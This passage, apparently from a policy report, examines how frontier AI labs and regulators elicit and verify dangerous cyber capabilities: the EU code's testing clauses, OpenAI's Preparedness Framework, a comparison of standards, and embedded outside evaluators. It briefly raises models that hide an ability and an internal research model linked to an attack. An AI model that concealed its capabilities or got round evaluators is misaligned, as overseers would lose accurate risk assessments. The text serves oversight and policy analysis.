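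Other clauses address several causes of underestimation described in earlier sections. Testers must have suitable access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also have engineering support to find bugs and refusals that could lower the score. Developers must weigh this access against the risk that someone steals the model, and protect the model accordingly.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One applies when the developer looks for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

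The other exception is for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment. Its scores on lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. This comparison could miss an increase in capability when a benchmark has become too easy to show which model is better at long attacks. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk, and must leave a wide safety margin for measurement errors. These conditions help only if the developer looks for differences that the benchmarks can't measure.

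The code also bars developers from storing or analysing what outside evaluators send to the model, or what it returns, without the evaluators' permission. This reduces the chance that private exercises end up in training data, and it lets evaluators use attack methods they don't want to share.

Signatories report their measures to the EU's AI Office, which must keep confidential information secret. This reasonably answers the objection that full disclosure would help attackers, but the public must then depend on the office to notice a weak test. The experts who led the drafting thought that the office had too few specialists in July 2025, and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

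In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared public information about eight developers' models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the code's elicitation clause. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests. All eight models are now old, and the comparison can show only whether a developer reported a method, not how well the developer used it.

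### What developers promise and report

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, commits the company to test with the best scaffolds available and a model variant that rarely refuses, and to treat the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development.

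The other two leading developers made similar promises in earlier versions of their policies. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic called for testing models without safety training that could hide an ability, and took account of the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. But the policy had no formal threshold for cyber attacks, and Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026. Google DeepMind included cyber thresholds in its February 2025 framework and promised to give models suitable scaffolding in tests.

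The definition of a threshold can require more elicitation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes a model at the Critical cyber level as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, "with the right tools and access". A failure with the wrong tools therefore can't show that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI had earlier concluded only that Astra might be Critical, and decided that it was Critical after running more evaluations.

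OpenAI largely judges its own compliance. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and can ask for more evaluation, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

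These rules are also changing. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which relates its practices to the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. In August, it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version could state how many attempts, tokens and days of testing OpenAI considers enough for each threshold.

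OpenAI's 2026 system cards contain some of these figures, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's time limits on ExploitGym and the hours and tools behind GPT-6 Astra's browser attack. With these details, a reader can compare the test's time and tools with an attacker's. To compare budgets, the reader would also need the number of tokens used or the cost, which most published test results leave out.

The problem was different in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6. The company's cyber tests had become too easy for the model, so a fuller account of attempts and token limits would not have shown how much more it could do. A reporting standard for cyber tests should therefore also require developers to disclose when a test has become too easy.

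| Standard | Who must follow it | Effort | Disclosure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR guidelines, March 2024 | Nobody | Basic fine-tuning, the best available scaffold, work on at least the five main causes of failure | Reasons for each failed run, and a declaration by the testers | Ideally, outsiders with the transcripts and a second team |
| AISI protocol, 2025 | AISI's researchers | A baseline, a pilot and a thorough search for better prompts | Good and bad results, shared within AISI | AISI itself |
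| NIST AI 800-2, draft of January 2026 | Nobody | Fixed budgets, such as 500,000 weighted tokens, for fair comparison | Settings such as reasoning effort | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| International Network guidance, July 2026 | Nobody | Separate items for tuning and for the final score, with several trials of each | Attempts, settings, safeguards and jailbreaks | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
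| EU code, July 2025 | Companies that sign it | State-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches relevant attackers | Reports to the AI Office | The AI Office, and usually outside evaluators |
| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | OpenAI | The best available scaffolds and a model that rarely refuses | Results in system cards | An internal group, with the final decision left to OpenAI's leadership |

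### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. These evaluators would work inside the company over a long period, instead of getting a nearly finished model for a few weeks.

A team of testers embedded with the developer could save much of the time that testers now spend on preparation. Like XBOW before GPT-5's release, the team could build its tools in advance around one version of a model and adapt them as the developer trains the next. It would also learn about bugs and checkpoint changes sooner.

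Embedded evaluators could test models that are never released to the public. Tests tied to a release would have missed the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's rule that Critical models need safeguards during development also requires earlier tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes protections at each stage: sandboxes during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model. Outsiders with continuous access could check whether these protections work before there is pressure to meet a release date.

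Continuous access would not remove the time limit, though. If a company releases a model five days after finishing the final version, an embedded team has five days to test that version before release, however well it knows the earlier ones. Its advantage is that it can start with better tools and continue testing after release.

A permanent team that always uses the same methods may also keep missing the same things, so it makes sense to keep short outside engagements alongside continuous access and use them to try methods the permanent team hasn't.

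Evaluators who work inside a company may also be less independent, because they need its permission to enter, to see internal models and perhaps to publish. METR already needed OpenAI's approval for the text of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Working on the developer's systems would also make it harder to keep test exercises secret from it. An embedded team would be more credible if its contract guaranteed access for a fixed term, let it publish unfavourable findings and prevented the company from ending the arrangement because of them.

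A company that waits for a red team to finish testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared rules that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. One aim is to keep cautious companies from falling behind commercially, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). Shared rules would reduce the commercial disadvantage of long tests, but only if developers notice in time that a model is about to cross a threshold.

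OpenAI is considering using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests to track progress. Researchers calculate it directly from the model's predictions, so a poor scaffold or a low turn limit can't distort it. But perplexity doesn't show whether a model can break into a network, and a better scaffold can make a model far more dangerous without changing its perplexity. Developers would still need long cyber tests to tell whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold.
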